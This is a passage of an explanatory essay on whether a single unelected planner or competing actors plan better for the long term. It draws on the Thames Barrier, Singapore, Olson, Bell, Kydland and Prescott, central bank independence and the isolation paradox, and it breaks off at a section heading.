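# Central Decision-Making, Competition and Long-Term Planning: The Case for a Single Planner and the Knowledge Problem

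## What is being compared

Central decision-making means that one person or body decides what a whole economy, country or organisation will do. Under competition, several decide separately, and the less successful lose customers, office or territory. Economists, political theorists and, more recently, writers on the future of humanity disagree about which arrangement plans better for results decades or centuries away. Defenders of the single planner point out that it has no election to win next year and no rival to keep up with. Critics, following the economist Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), answer that the knowledge a good plan needs is scattered among many people, so no planner can collect all of it. Flood defence is a useful example because someone has to pay for a sea wall long before the storm that justifies it.

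### A barrier for London

The Thames Barrier is a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich that keeps North Sea storm surges out of London. According to the Greenwich Wire (2026), a local news site, the pressure to build it came from the flood of 1953. Officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974 and the Queen opened the barrier in 1984, thirty-one years after the flood. It cost £535 million, or about £2.6 billion at today's prices.

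London now has to plan and build another barrier. Under the timetable in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Environment Agency, which runs the current barrier, must choose its successor by 2040 and have it working by 2070. In August 2026, however, officials told the *Financial Times* that London may need the replacement between 2050 and 2060, and that it would cost at least £20 billion and take up to thirty years to build. If building takes the full thirty years, starting in 2040 would just meet the 2070 deadline, but a barrier needed by 2050 would have to have been started in 2020. The current barrier protects the homes of more than 1.4 million people, worth £321 billion by the figures Rosanes gives for the insurance trade in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*. Most of the money for the replacement would be spent well before 2050,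 while most of the benefit would come after it.

An authority that nobody could overrule would have the simplest procedure. Its engineers would estimate the cost of each site and the damage from each size of flood. Its rulers would decide how heavily to weigh a loss in 2060 against a pound spent in 2027, then take the land, levy the tax and build, without bargaining with anyone. The result would depend on how much the rulers cared about the Londoners of the 2060s and how accurate the estimates were.

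Singapore comes fairly close to this. It holds elections, but the same party has governed since 1959. Its planners first sketched "Long Island", a stretch of reclaimed land to shield the low-lying East Coast, in 1991, and the government announced the project in 2019, according to the planning authority URA's *A Flood Resilient City & Coast*. Preparatory works are due to start at the end of 2026, according to the Tribune. The idea has evidently survived among Singapore's planners for thirty-five years, which is longer than London took to get from the flood to a finished barrier. The comparison is loose, because a disaster had made London's project urgent.

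In Britain many more people and bodies have a say in the decision. The Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100* puts the cost of all the estuary's defences from 2023 to 2100 at £16.2 billion, which is about half as much again as the 2012 estimate and already less than the price that officials now mention for the barrier alone. The national flood grant will not cover this cost, and the Agency can draw on the grant only if it also secures contributions from those who benefit. The Agency is responsible for just 12 per cent of the more than 3,000 defences along the Thames, according to its *Have your say on future of Thames Estuary flood risk*. A thirty-year building programme would run through at least five general elections, any of which could bring in ministers who want to spend the money on something else. In the letter in UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*, the plan's own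 advisers ask the environment secretary for a long-term funding solution and for legal standing in the planning system, both of which would make it harder for a later minister to let the plan lapse. Elections can also press ministers to maintain the defences, since the people who live behind them can vote.

Firms would start from what they could sell. Economics textbooks treat a dike as a public good because it protects everybody behind it, whether or not they paid, so each person waits for the others and nobody builds. *Wresting Land from the Sea* (Bagus 2006), a libertarian critique of that reasoning, describes how a firm could profit from a dike. An entrepreneur buys land that floods, builds a dike around it and sells the plots at the higher price of dry land. A covenant attached to the land requires every later owner to maintain the dike. Buyers pay now for safety they expect to enjoy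 for decades, so the firm earns money now from a distant benefit. Bagus's historical case is the Frisian coast of the North Sea, where villagers built ring dikes about a thousand years ago without a state and had joined them into a continuous line by 1300. Each landholder maintained his own section and had to help with the others' in an emergency or face severe penalties. This is good evidence that people can build dikes without a state, but weaker evidence about competing firms, because the villagers' dike associations look more like small self-governing communities than businesses.

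London is a harder case because its land already has owners and the water comes in at the lowest gap. If three neighbours build walls of six, six and four metres, all three have four metres of protection. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, named this the weakest-link rule, under which everyone gets the smallest amount that anyone provides. An owner who skimps lowers his own protection as well as his neighbours', so he is less tempted to let others pay. But one owner who cannot or will not build leaves them all unprotected. Bagus replies that a person who refuses has shown that he prefers the risk, and that his neighbours remain free to wall their own plots or move away. How convincing this is depends on whether walling a single plot is practical, as it was for a Frisian village but hardly is for a flat in Westminster.

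Competing insurers already cover part of the London flood risk. Flood Re, the scheme that holds down premiums for British homes at high risk of flooding, is due to close in 2039. Insurers should then charge closer to the full risk, and an ageing barrier would begin to raise household premiums.

### The terms

A *unitary decision-maker*, or single planner, is a person, body or system whose decisions no rival or electorate can overrule within its domain. Mookherjee (2006), in *Decentralization, Hierarchies, and Incentives*, calls a large company "in many ways a miniature economy", and its head office can be a single planner inside the company while being one competitor among many outside it. The Environment Agency, despite its expertise, is not a single planner, because ministers can overrule it and voters can remove the ministers. A dictator who has to keep his generals content is not one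 either, because they can overrule him even if voters can't.

In a *competitive system*, several actors (firms, parties or states) decide independently and can displace one another. These actors still plan. Hayek described competition as "decentralized planning by many separate persons", and said the dispute was over who should plan, one authority for the whole economic system or many individuals. He placed monopoly, in which an organised industry plans for itself, halfway between the two.

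*Long-term planning* means choosing actions now for results a decade or more away, and keeping to them or revising them as evidence comes in. A planner can fail by dropping a sound plan when it becomes inconvenient or, just as badly, by keeping a plan that the evidence no longer supports. In its first full review of the Thames plan, the Environment Agency brought forward the deadline for upgrading the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. Measuring foresight by how rarely a government changes its plans would wrongly count that revision as a lapse.

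### Firms, parties and states

Arguments for and against competition often conflate competition between firms, parties and states, though each is decided differently. Firms compete for customers, and a firm that misjudges them shrinks, closes or sells itself to a rival. Parties compete for votes at scheduled elections, and the loser usually survives to try again at the next one. States compete for territory, trade, people and military advantage, and no higher authority decides who wins. Bostrom (2005) observes in *What is a Singleton?* that when a state stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states may still overtake or invade it, some of its people may emigrate, and techniques developed elsewhere may seep in.

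A society can have any one of these kinds of competition without the others. The Soviet Union allowed no rival parties and very little rivalry between firms, yet it competed with the United States for four decades. In China today, firms compete hard under a single ruling party. Bostrom counts a democratic world republic as one form of "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Such a republic would end competition between states but could keep it between parties.

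Evidence about one kind of competition is therefore a poor guide to another. Soviet shortages are evidence of what happens to an economy without competing firms, but they are poor evidence on whether elections make governments plan less far ahead. Arms races are a harmful result of rivalry between states, but they are no reason to merge two shipping companies.

### Information, computation and authority

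"Centralised" is equally loose. Information is centralised when the facts needed for a decision sit in one place. Computation is centralised when one body works out the answer from those facts. Authority is centralised when one body can choose the aim and enforce the answer. Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) separate the first two in *Computational foundations of the human world*. They note that the information for a collective decision almost always starts out dispersed through the population, while the computing can be anything from fully central to fully distributed. Economists who study firms have long treated authority separately. In Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek's model in *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?*, division managers hold private information about local conditions, and the company's only formal tool is choosing who gets the right to decide.

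An auction shows that the three can be separated. Suppose three people want a riverside warehouse and the seller holds a sealed-bid second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The bids are £900,000, £700,000 and £400,000, so the first bidder takes the warehouse for £700,000. The auctioneer has gathered every bid and done all the computing, but she has not chosen anyone's aims. One bidder may want flats and another a boatyard, and she only has the authority to apply a rule that everybody knew beforehand. She also has little information, since she knows the three bids but not the bidders' reasons for them.

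An election commission is in a similar position, since it collects and counts votes without deciding what voters should want. In an idealised market, nobody does the sum, and prices emerge from many separate trades. Armies mix these elements. Reports go up the chain of command and orders come down, while officers on the ground have some freedom to act on what they see.

Sea defences show that authority can be centralised without centralising knowledge. More than 14,000 people have given their views on the Singapore scheme, according to Mothership's *Over 14,000 have contributed feedback to East Coast's 'Long Island' coastal project* (2026). The agencies have gathered information from the public, but the government still makes the decision. In one part of the Thames estuary, an Act of 1879 allows the Environment Agency to carry out works on flood defences it does not own and recover the cost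 from the owners. It has this power even if an owner knows more about the defences than it does.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. A faster computer helps with computation, but a planner would still have to find out what the would-be boatyard owner knows about the demand for moorings. Having both the computer and that knowledge would not give anyone the right to overrule him.

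### Years, decades and centuries

Plans for the Thames cover different lengths of time. The shortest is the regional flood committee's strategy, Thames RFCC (2026), which sets priorities for the coming decade and informs an investment programme for 2026 to 2029. Most of the officials who approve a scheme on that timescale will still be at work when the results come in, and their superiors can hold them to account.

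Planning over decades is different. A minister who picks the new barrier in 2040 will probably have left politics, and may well have died, by the time it operates in 2070, although many of the taxpayers who paid for it will be living behind it. Forecasts also change over such a period. When the current barrier opened, its builders expected it to last until 2030. The Environment Agency later extended that to 2070, and its officials now speak of 2050 to 2060. These estimates changed by ten to forty years, even though the Agency owns the barrier and can inspect it whenever it likes.

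When a plan spans centuries, nobody who decides on it or pays for it will see the outcome, and nobody can ask the people who will live with it what they want. Public plans seldom reach that far. The Environment Agency's Thames plan has an unusually long horizon, but its last phase runs from 2050 to 2100, so it covers less than eighty years from its 2023 revision. A company's success with ten-year investments, or a government's with a thirty-year barrier, is weak evidence of what either could do over three hundred years.

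### Where the two sides come from

The older literature began in 1920, when the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises argued that an economy without markets for capital goods, such as machinery, could not allocate its resources rationally. This started what economists call the calculation debate. In the 1930s the socialist economist Oskar Lange replied that a planning board could find workable prices by trial and error. Hayek's 1945 article shifted the debate from calculation to knowledge. According to the economist Lynne Kiesling, Leonid Hurwicz later developed mechanism design, the study of rules that lead people to reveal and act on what they privately know, partly to test the logic of the exchange between Lange and Hayek.

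The more recent literature concerns humanity's long-term future. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson published a model of a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources they are racing for. Bostrom drew on this model in 2005 when he set out the advantages and dangers of a single authority at the top of the world order, an idea he had first published in informal remarks in 2002. While Hayek had written about factory managers adjusting from day to day to a shortage of tin or screws, Bostrom wrote about arms races, the settlement of space and the direction of human evolution.

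## The argument that rulers without elections can look further ahead

A minister who faces an election in three years has a reason to leave building a new sea wall to a successor, who will have the same reason to delay. Many committed democrats accept this. In *Democratic Reform, Intergenerational Justice and the Challenges of the Long-Term*, Caney argues that short-term thinking dominates political life, so governments neglect both the later years of people now alive and future generations. Caney wants to reform democracy, but others blame elections themselves and think a ruler who doesn't face them will plan further ahead.

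### Lee, Bell and Olson

The best-known version of the claim is named after Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?*, describe the "Lee thesis" as the view that autocrats are well placed to make decisions that hurt now and help later when voters and a hostile press cannot punish them. Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, uses "Lee hypothesis" for the broader belief that undemocratic governments are better at economic development.

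Lee himself talked more about order than about time horizons. "A country must first have economic development, then democracy may follow," he said in Tokyo in *Democracy and Human Rights for the World* (1992). He argued that most elected governments in new countries had failed to establish the stability and discipline that development needs. His strongest example was the Philippines and Pakistan, where most voters were peasants but most legislators were landlords. The landlords had blocked land reform and kept their peasants' children out of school, preferring them "uneducated but loyal". Land reform and schooling pay off over a generation, and on Lee's account elected legislatures had refused both. He had spoken more directly about time horizons in 1984, when he told Singapore's parliament that every fourth year of American politics brought paralysis and that America's allies had to start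 afresh with each new president. He did not want rulers who answered to nobody, however. In the Tokyo speech he called for leaders who behave as trustees, and suggested that poor countries might begin, as Britain and America did, with property and educational qualifications for voting.

Sen replies that the policies behind East Asia's growth, including schooling, land reform and openness to trade, did not require an authoritarian government. Lee's point about landlords is a fair answer for some countries, but not for all. Elected governments in the Indian state of Kerala abolished landlordism around 1970. Sen also objects that the thesis rests on a few selected successes, and he points out that democratic Botswana grew as fast as almost any country. Only statistics on many countries can settle this second objection.

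Daniel A. Bell, a political philosopher who has spent much of his career in China, makes a more principled case. He defends "political meritocracy", in which rulers are chosen by examinations, their record in lower office and the judgement of colleagues. Bell (2018), in *Introduction to The China Model*, lists four flaws of elections, and one of them, "the tyranny of the voting community", bears directly on planning. When the needs of voters seriously conflict with those of people who cannot vote, such as foreigners and future generations, the voters almost always win. The argument applies even to honest and diligent politicians, because a faithful representative of today's voters would still neglect the Londoners of 2100, who have no vote.

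In an article partly reposted in Hot Air's *Chinese democracy isn't inevitable* (2015), Bell also argues that elected leaders spend much of their time raising money and repeating the same speech, and that parties have less reason to train officials for high office when the key people change with each election. He says China's leaders, who then served ten-year terms, could think further ahead. He thinks good training requires one-party rule, because able people will not accept decades of training unless they can count on a post at the end. *The China Model*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, accepts many of Bell's doubts about elections but argues that trainees only need worthwhile work while their party is out of power, and that American society already provides it.

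Bell's two real-world examples are weak support for his argument. He cites Singapore's president, who can veto policies that would harm future generations, but Singaporeans elect that president. He also relies on China's ten-year terms, but China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency in 2018 and Xi Jinping began a third term in 2023, so the ten-year pattern lasted only as long as the top leader wanted it to. ChinaFile's *The Problem With the China Model* accuses Bell of describing an imaginary China. He concedes a large gap between the ideal and the reality, and thinks the government may at some point have to win the people's consent in a referendum. These problems don't refute his argument about voters and the unborn, which concerns elections rather than China, but that argument gives no reason to expect an unelected ruler to care about the unborn either.

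The economist Mancur Olson argued that even a selfish ruler can have reason to plan ahead. *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) starts with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy the best government because the king owns the country and, like any householder, fixes the wiring when it goes wrong. Olson compares the ruler to a bandit. A roving bandit takes everything and moves on, so his victims stop producing anything worth taking. If he settles down, drives off the other bandits and takes a predictable share each year, they have reason to work and save, and he collects more. Olson calls him a stationary bandit with an *encompassing interest* in the country, meaning a stake in its total income large enough to make public works worth paying for out of his own takings.

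Suppose a ruler's taxes capture a third of any rise in national income and a dike would cost him 10. If the dike raises national income by 36, he collects 12 and builds it. If it raises national income by only 24, he would collect 8, so he refuses, even though the dike would leave the country as a whole 14 better off. In general, he keeps spending until the last unit spent adds three units to national income, because his third of that gain just covers the unit he spent.

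An elected majority can have a bigger stake than the bandit does, because its members tax the country and also earn their living in it. If they earn a third of national income in the market on top of the third they collect in taxes, the smaller dike is worth 16 to them and they build it. By Olson's rule, however, a lobby with 1 per cent of the country's income has no reason to stop grabbing until each pound it wins costs the whole country a hundred. So the bandit may well build more than a government run by lobbies, but less than one backed by a broad majority.

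### What elections do to an incumbent

The classic explanation for why elected politicians would be short-sighted is the *political business cycle*, which William Nordhaus modelled in 1975. According to Dubois, Åkerman had already shown in 1947 that American business cycles between 1830 and 1945 followed the four-year presidential calendar. In the model, as Nordhaus restates it in *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (1989), voters judge a government by how the economy has been doing and do not try to predict what comes next. A government can reduce unemployment for a while by stimulating the economy, but this raises inflation both now and later. It therefore fights inflation early in its term and stimulates the economy as the election approaches. Because the later inflation comes after the vote, each government in turn does this, and inflation drifts towards a permanently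 higher level.

One objection to the model is that voters learn. If they know as much as the politicians and look ahead, they will recognize a pre-election boom as an attempt to win votes, and a government that knows this won't create one. Carlsen notes that the model has also done badly in most statistical tests.

Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, show that incumbents can underinvest even when nobody is fooled. Voters in their model want to keep able politicians, but they see only current results and cannot tell how much an incumbent has set aside for the future. For example, an average politician might be able to deliver public services worth 5, but maintaining flood gates out of public view would use up 2 of that. If voters expect every incumbent to skip the maintenance, they take services worth 5 as a sign of average ability. A politician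 who skips it gains no advantage, because voters expected that, but one who does it delivers only 3, looks incompetent and loses.

The more a politician here can improve his odds of re-election by looking good today, the more he neglects the long term. In turbulent times, voters can learn little about ability from results, so the temptation weakens and incumbents invest more. A one-term limit would remove the temptation altogether, but it would also remove a reason for politicians to work hard and prevent voters from keeping a good one. Bonfiglioli and Gancia think that such a limit can be worth having only when long-term policies matter more than effort and selection, and when the private rewards of office are high.

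In *Governing for the long term*, the political scientist Alan Jacobs (2011) compares the history of pension policy in four countries to find what stops elected governments from investing. He identifies three obstacles that any policy with early costs and late benefits has to overcome. The first is electoral risk. Voters give politics little attention, so a government can lose votes by raising pension contributions while the solvency this secures for 2050 goes unnoticed. The second is prediction, because the effects of a long-term policy are complicated and a government has to believe in them before it will invest. The third is what he calls institutional capacity. Organised groups would usually rather win a transfer from somebody else today than accept a sacrifice now for a gain later, so a government needs institutions strong enough to hold them to such a bargain.

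Elected governments sometimes clear all three. In 1997 Canada's federal government and most of its provinces agreed to raise pension contributions from under 6 per cent of covered earnings to 9.9 per cent by 2003, and to invest the surplus for later pensioners. Jacobs (2016), in *Policy making for the long term in advanced democracies*, stresses that democratic governments differ widely in how willing they are to make such investments. Since all of them hold elections, this variation weakens the case for blaming elections as such.

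Abolishing elections would remove only the first hurdle. An autocrat finds it as hard as anyone else to predict when the Thames Barrier will wear out. He must also satisfy organised groups, such as officers, party bosses and favoured businessmen, who may be just as keen on a transfer today. He deals with fewer groups than a coalition government does, which may make it easier to reach a bargain, but any one of them may be able to overthrow him.

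### A project that pays in year twelve

How much further ahead an autocrat looks than an elected leader depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a project requires a leader to give up 10 units of money or goodwill now and returns 30 in year twelve. Assume for now that he counts the return only if he is still in office. An elected leader who faces three elections before then, with a 60 per cent chance of winning each, has a 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 21.6 per cent chance of still being in office. His expected return is 6.5, less than the 10 he would give up, so he refuses. An autocrat with a 3 per cent risk of losing power each year has a 69 per cent chance of lasting twelve years, so he expects 20.8 and accepts. If his yearly risk is 15 per cent, he expects 4.3 and refuses.

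| Leader | Chance of still ruling in year 12 | Expected return on a cost of 10 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected, 60% chance at each of three elections | 22% | 6.5 | Refuses |
| Elected, 90% chance at each of three elections | 73% | 21.9 | Accepts |
| Autocrat, 3% risk of removal a year | 69% | 20.8 | Accepts |
| Autocrat, 15% risk of removal a year | 14% | 4.3 | Refuses |

In this calculation, elections matter only through their effect on a ruler's chance of staying in power. Any ruler with a better than one-in-three chance of still ruling in year twelve accepts. To reach that threshold, an elected leader needs about a 69 per cent chance of winning each election, and an autocrat needs a yearly coup risk below about 9 per cent. The elected leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning each election does slightly better than the secure autocrat.

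In the Edwin L. Godkin Lecture (2024) at Harvard, Lee Hsien Loong, Lee Kuan Yew's son and Singapore's prime minister until that year, said that Singapore's ministers have to win elections but are likely to win them if they deliver results, so they have "every incentive not to kick the can down the road". His party had by then won fifteen elections in a row. As an example of what this security allowed, he cited a rise in the consumption tax, soon after the pandemic, to pay for the health care of an ageing population. He also insisted that voters could still vote the party out. If he is right, Singapore, the source of the Lee thesis, is evidence for secure tenure but provides little evidence about doing without elections. A sceptic would add that ministers who win fifteen times in a row face a weak opposition, and that their security may come from that weakness as much as from their results.

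This result depends heavily on the assumption that leaders care only about returns they collect in person. Suppose that the first politician in the table places some value on the benefit even if a successor gets the credit, because he cares about his party, his reputation or his grandchildren. The project passes if he values that benefit at about 15 per cent or more of what it would be worth to him in office. A modest amount of public spirit would therefore lead him to the same decision as the secure autocrat on this project, though not on one that cost twice as much.

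Olson argued that an autocrat so insecure that he cares only about getting through the next year has the same incentives as a roving bandit. He gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, and by repudiating his debts and printing money.

### Promises that nobody can enforce

Even a secure and far-sighted ruler faces a problem that elections do not cause. Other people make most of a country's investments, and they have to believe his promises about what he will do after they have spent their money. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that a plan that is best today stops being best for the planner once others have relied on it. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. If people were certain that the government would never protect houses there,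 they would not build any. But once the houses are standing, the sensible thing is to protect them with dams and levees. People can foresee this, so they build. The government Kydland and Prescott describe is well informed and wants what its citizens want, so choosing wiser or kinder rulers, as Bell would, does not solve the problem.

The problem is worse when the ruler wants the money for himself. Suppose that a factory costs 100 to build and yields 150, and that the ruler promises to tax the yield at 20 per cent. The owner would pay 30 and keep 120, a profit of 20, so the factory is worth building. Once it is built, however, the owner cannot recover the 100, and the ruler can gain by breaking his promise. A tax of 60 per cent would bring him 90 instead of 30 and leave the owner with 60, a loss of 40. An investor who foresees this will not build, so the ruler's power to change the tax at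 will leaves him with no revenue. If he could bind himself to the 20 per cent rate, he would collect 30 and the investor would make 20.

He may still keep his word to protect future business. If one such factory goes up every year, and nobody builds again after a broken promise, honesty brings in 30 a year for as long as he rules, while cheating brings in 90 once. For the autocrat with a 3 per cent yearly risk of removal, honesty is worth 1,000 in expectation. Even at 15 per cent it is worth 200. But the temptation grows with the amount he can take. If ten finished factories fall due for tax in the same year, with one more to come in each later year, cheating brings in 900. Honesty is then worth 1,270 to the first ruler and 470 to the second, so only the second breaks his promise. Investors cannot observe which kind of ruler they face, and a bad harvest or a restless army can turn a secure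 ruler into an insecure one.

Olson thought that an autocrat's promises are "never completely credible", because by definition he can overrule any judge in the country. The political economist James Robinson went further in 1998. Millemaci and colleagues quote him as saying that secure property and the rule of law are "essentially antagonistic" to keeping a dictator in power. They also report his point that some rulers wrecked economies in which they had a huge stake. But they point out that some autocrats did protect property and their countries grew fast, which weakens his position.

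A ruler can make promises more credible by letting foreign judges hear disputes. Singapore courted multinational companies from the start, and until 1994 it allowed some appeals from its courts to go to the Privy Council in London. A company that can build its next plant in another country is also harder to cheat than a farmer who can't move his field. In both cases, the promise was credible because someone outside the government's control could punish a breach, which meant the government was no longer a single planner on that subject.

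### England after 1688

Historians have tested the commitment argument most thoroughly on the English crown. The Stuart kings extracted forced loans, sold monopolies and dismissed judges who ruled against them, and in 1672 Charles II stopped repaying much of what he owed the London bankers. In 1688 William of Orange invaded, James II fled, and the settlement that followed gave Parliament control of taxation and borrowing. An Act of 1701 then barred the king from dismissing judges at will. Olson attributes the settlement to a balance of forces in which no victorious faction was strong enough to rule alone, so each preferred a parliament that included them all and courts that none of them controlled.

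Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argued that these limits on the crown made its promises believable. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million nine years later, so lenders were willing to lend far more to a king who could no longer cheat them. The interest rate on government borrowing fell from as much as 14 per cent in the early 1690s to about 3 per cent in the 1730s. If North and Weingast are right, limiting the king's power allowed him to finance longer and larger undertakings than his predecessors could, the reverse of what the Lee thesis suggests.

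Later work has weakened this claim considerably. Gregory Clark (1996), in *The Political Foundations of Modern Economic Growth*, examined the returns on land and other private assets from 1540 to 1800 and found no sign that the revolution of 1688 changed them, as it should have if owners had suddenly felt safer. Private property seems to have been secure long before then. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional Reforms, Financial Development and Sovereign Debt*, found that the cost of government borrowing stayed high and volatile for decades after the revolution and moved mainly with wars and political instability. David Stasavage (2007), in *Partisan Politics and Public Debt*, linked lower rates to the dominance of the Whigs, the party to which many of the government's creditors belonged. On his reading, Parliament kept its promises to creditors because they had seats in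 it.

The claim about public debt still holds if the effect is understood as slower and more conditional, but the claim that 1688 made private property safe looks wrong. Stasavage's finding also suggests that a parliament alone does not protect creditors, since a majority hostile to them could have lawfully defaulted.

### Heirs and ageing rulers

A forty-year promise has to outlast the person who made it, and Olson thought this was particularly difficult in autocracies. An absolute ruler cannot tolerate any body strong enough to install his successor, because it would also be strong enough to remove him, so nobody can be sure what will happen when he dies. Naming an heir does not solve this problem, because the heir gives the ruler's discontented followers someone to rally around and may grow impatient to take power.

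Hereditary monarchy eases both problems, which may explain why so many societies put up with it despite what Olson calls the "near-zero probability" that a king's son is the best person for the job. A king who expects his son to inherit has a reason to care about year forty, and a young son usually has time to wait. In *Delivering Stability*, Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell (2014) studied monarchs in 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 and found that those who passed the crown to the eldest son were less likely to lose it by force than those under other rules of succession. Among modern leaders, Besley and Reynal-Querol found faster growth under hereditary rulers where little else constrained them. But Millemaci and colleagues report that such rulers make up only 6.4 per cent of the sample by that study's main definition, so a defence of autocracy based on its dynasties applies only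 to a rare kind.

Most autocrats have no such arrangement, and they get old. On ordinary life tables, a man of eighty has at best about a one-in-three chance of reaching ninety-two. Even if nobody tries to depose him, the project in the table is worth no more than 10 to him, and he has no clear reason to start it unless he cares who comes next. Jong-A-Pin and Mierau, whom Millemaci and colleagues also cite, found that growth deteriorates as autocrats age. A shrinking horizon could explain this, but so could failing health or stale advisers. The evidence on tenure is more favorable to the Lee thesis. Clague and colleagues concluded that autocrats who had been in power for a long time protected property better than those with a weak grip on power. Together, the two findings suggest that an autocrat's best years for planning come in the middle of his rule, once he is secure and before he is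 old.

Olson concluded that fast growth under a capable dictator lasts for "the ruling span of one or two dictators". He admitted that elected leaders often have even shorter horizons than autocrats, and that democracies lose a good deal as a result. But in an established democracy, the courts stay in place when the government changes. People there set up trusts for their great-grandchildren and foundations meant to last indefinitely, which suggests that they expect their legal rights to survive any number of elections.

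### Handing the decision to someone else

The usual democratic reply to the Lee thesis is that other bodies can outlast governments, as courts can. Voters who know that their politicians are short-sighted can take a decision away from them and give it to officials with long terms, a narrow task and protection from dismissal. Central banks are the example economists have studied most. A government that sets interest rates itself will be tempted to cut them before an election, as in Nordhaus's model. It also has a time-inconsistency problem, because once workers and firms have signed contracts based on a promise of low inflation, a little extra inflation temporarily raises employment. People come to expect this, and the country ends up with higher inflation but no extra jobs. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Kenneth Rogoff (1985) proposed appointing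 a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does and letting that person set policy without interference.

The early evidence for independent central banks looked very good. In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Average inflation was around 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and around 8 per cent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent. The countries with independent banks did not have slower growth or higher unemployment.

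A correlation across sixteen countries cannot show that independence was the cause. Adam Posen's *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995) argued that countries with a financial sector strongly opposed to inflation get both low inflation and an independent central bank, so the law itself may do little. Britain offers a cleaner comparison because it changed its rules on a known date, giving the Bank of England control of interest rates in May 1997. *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, by Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010), used bond prices to measure the inflation that investors expected many years ahead. Before 1997 that figure jumped with each piece of economic news, and afterwards it hardly moved. In the United States, whose central bank was independent but had no explicit inflation target, it continued to jump. Both independence and the published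 target seem to have mattered.

An autocrat can copy a law that makes the central bank independent, but he has more trouble convincing people that he will respect it. Cristina Bodea and Raymond Hicks (2015), in *Price Stability and Central Bank Independence*, examined 78 countries from 1973 to 2008. They found that legal independence restrained the printing of money in democracies, where an opposition and a free press can expose interference, but not in dictatorships. Elections do not guarantee independence in practice, however. Turkey's president dismissed three central bank governors between 2019 and 2021, and inflation passed 80 per cent in 2022.

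Delegation provides part of the benefit claimed in the Lee thesis by keeping voters and their representatives out of a decision on which they would be short-sighted. It does not require a ruler whom nobody can remove, and it seems to work best where there is no such ruler. However, it does nothing to overcome Jacobs's hurdle of prediction. British inflation, for example, reached 11 per cent in October 2022 under an independent central bank that had not foreseen it.

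Flood defence is harder to delegate to unelected officials than interest rates. A central bank has one numerical target and can act without a vote of funds, while a flood barrier requires someone to find the money and decide whose land it stands on. The Dutch have partly delegated flood defence through the Delta Act of 2012, which created a commissioner to propose flood works and a dedicated fund of more than €1 billion a year, with money earmarked decades ahead. Parliament still approves the budget every year and could repeal the Act.

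## The argument from investments that pay only if made together

Dutch taxpayers cannot opt out of the Delta fund, even if they worry little about floods. One justification for committing money in this way is that politicians are short-sighted. Another, which would hold even if everybody were patient, is that some investments are worth making only if many other people make them too. People who care a great deal about 2070 may therefore still do too little for it. In some cases each person would rather leave the investing to everyone else, and in others each is willing to invest but doesn't want to be the only one.

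### Saving that nobody does alone

Suppose that 100 people can each save one unit for the future by giving up something worth 1 to them today. Each unit saved brings a future benefit that every one of the 100 values today at 0.02, after allowing for the wait. Whatever the others do, a person who saves gives up 1 and gains only 0.02 from his own saving, so he is 0.98 worse off than if he hadn't saved. Even if the other 99 save, he gains 1.98 by not saving and only 1 by saving, so nobody saves. If all 100 saved, each would give up 1 and receive 100 × 0.02 = 2, which would leave him 1 better off than if nobody saved. All 100 would therefore have reason to vote for a law that forced everyone to save.

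Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin developed this argument in the early 1960s, and economists call it the *isolation paradox*. Someone who cares about the next generation in general, as well as his own children, may refuse to save another pound for posterity by himself and yet support a tax that takes a pound from everybody.

If the saver could leave the whole return to his own grandchildren, and valued that at 1.10, he would save without any law. Much private saving is like this, so the paradox applies mainly to public goods, such as basic science, a stable climate or a sea wall.

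To know whether the law would help, the government also needs a good estimate of how much people value each unit. If they valued it at 0.008 instead of 0.02, universal saving would bring each person 0.80 at a cost of 1, so forcing everyone to save would leave each of them 0.20 worse off. Nobody saves voluntarily in either case, so the government cannot learn which case it faces by watching what people do.

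Some economists concluded from the paradox that if the market interest rate reflects only what people do in isolation, governments should perhaps use a lower discount rate to appraise public projects. The discount rate converts later benefits into today's money. For example, preventing £5 billion of flood damage in fifty years' time is worth about £700 million today at 4 per cent and £1.86 billion at 2 per cent, so a flood barrier that costs £1 billion passes only at the lower rate.

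Warr and Wright (1981), in *The Isolation Paradox and the Discount Rate for Benefit-Cost Analysis*, rejected this conclusion. They built a three-period model with the same kind of concern for later generations as earlier writers had assumed, and found that the market rate is the right discount rate whether or not the paradox holds. This is plausible because £1 billion invested at 4 per cent grows to about £7.1 billion in fifty years, which is more than the damage the barrier would prevent. If somebody can keep such a fund intact for that long, people who want to do more for posterity should prefer it to the barrier. So the paradox may justify more saving, but it is a weak reason to choose projects with low returns.

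Sen (1967), in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount*, distinguished the paradox from a milder difficulty, the *assurance problem*, in which each person would gladly contribute if he were confident that the others would. Reassurance is enough to make him contribute without compulsion. Building factories in a poor country may be a problem of this kind.

### Factories that need each other's customers

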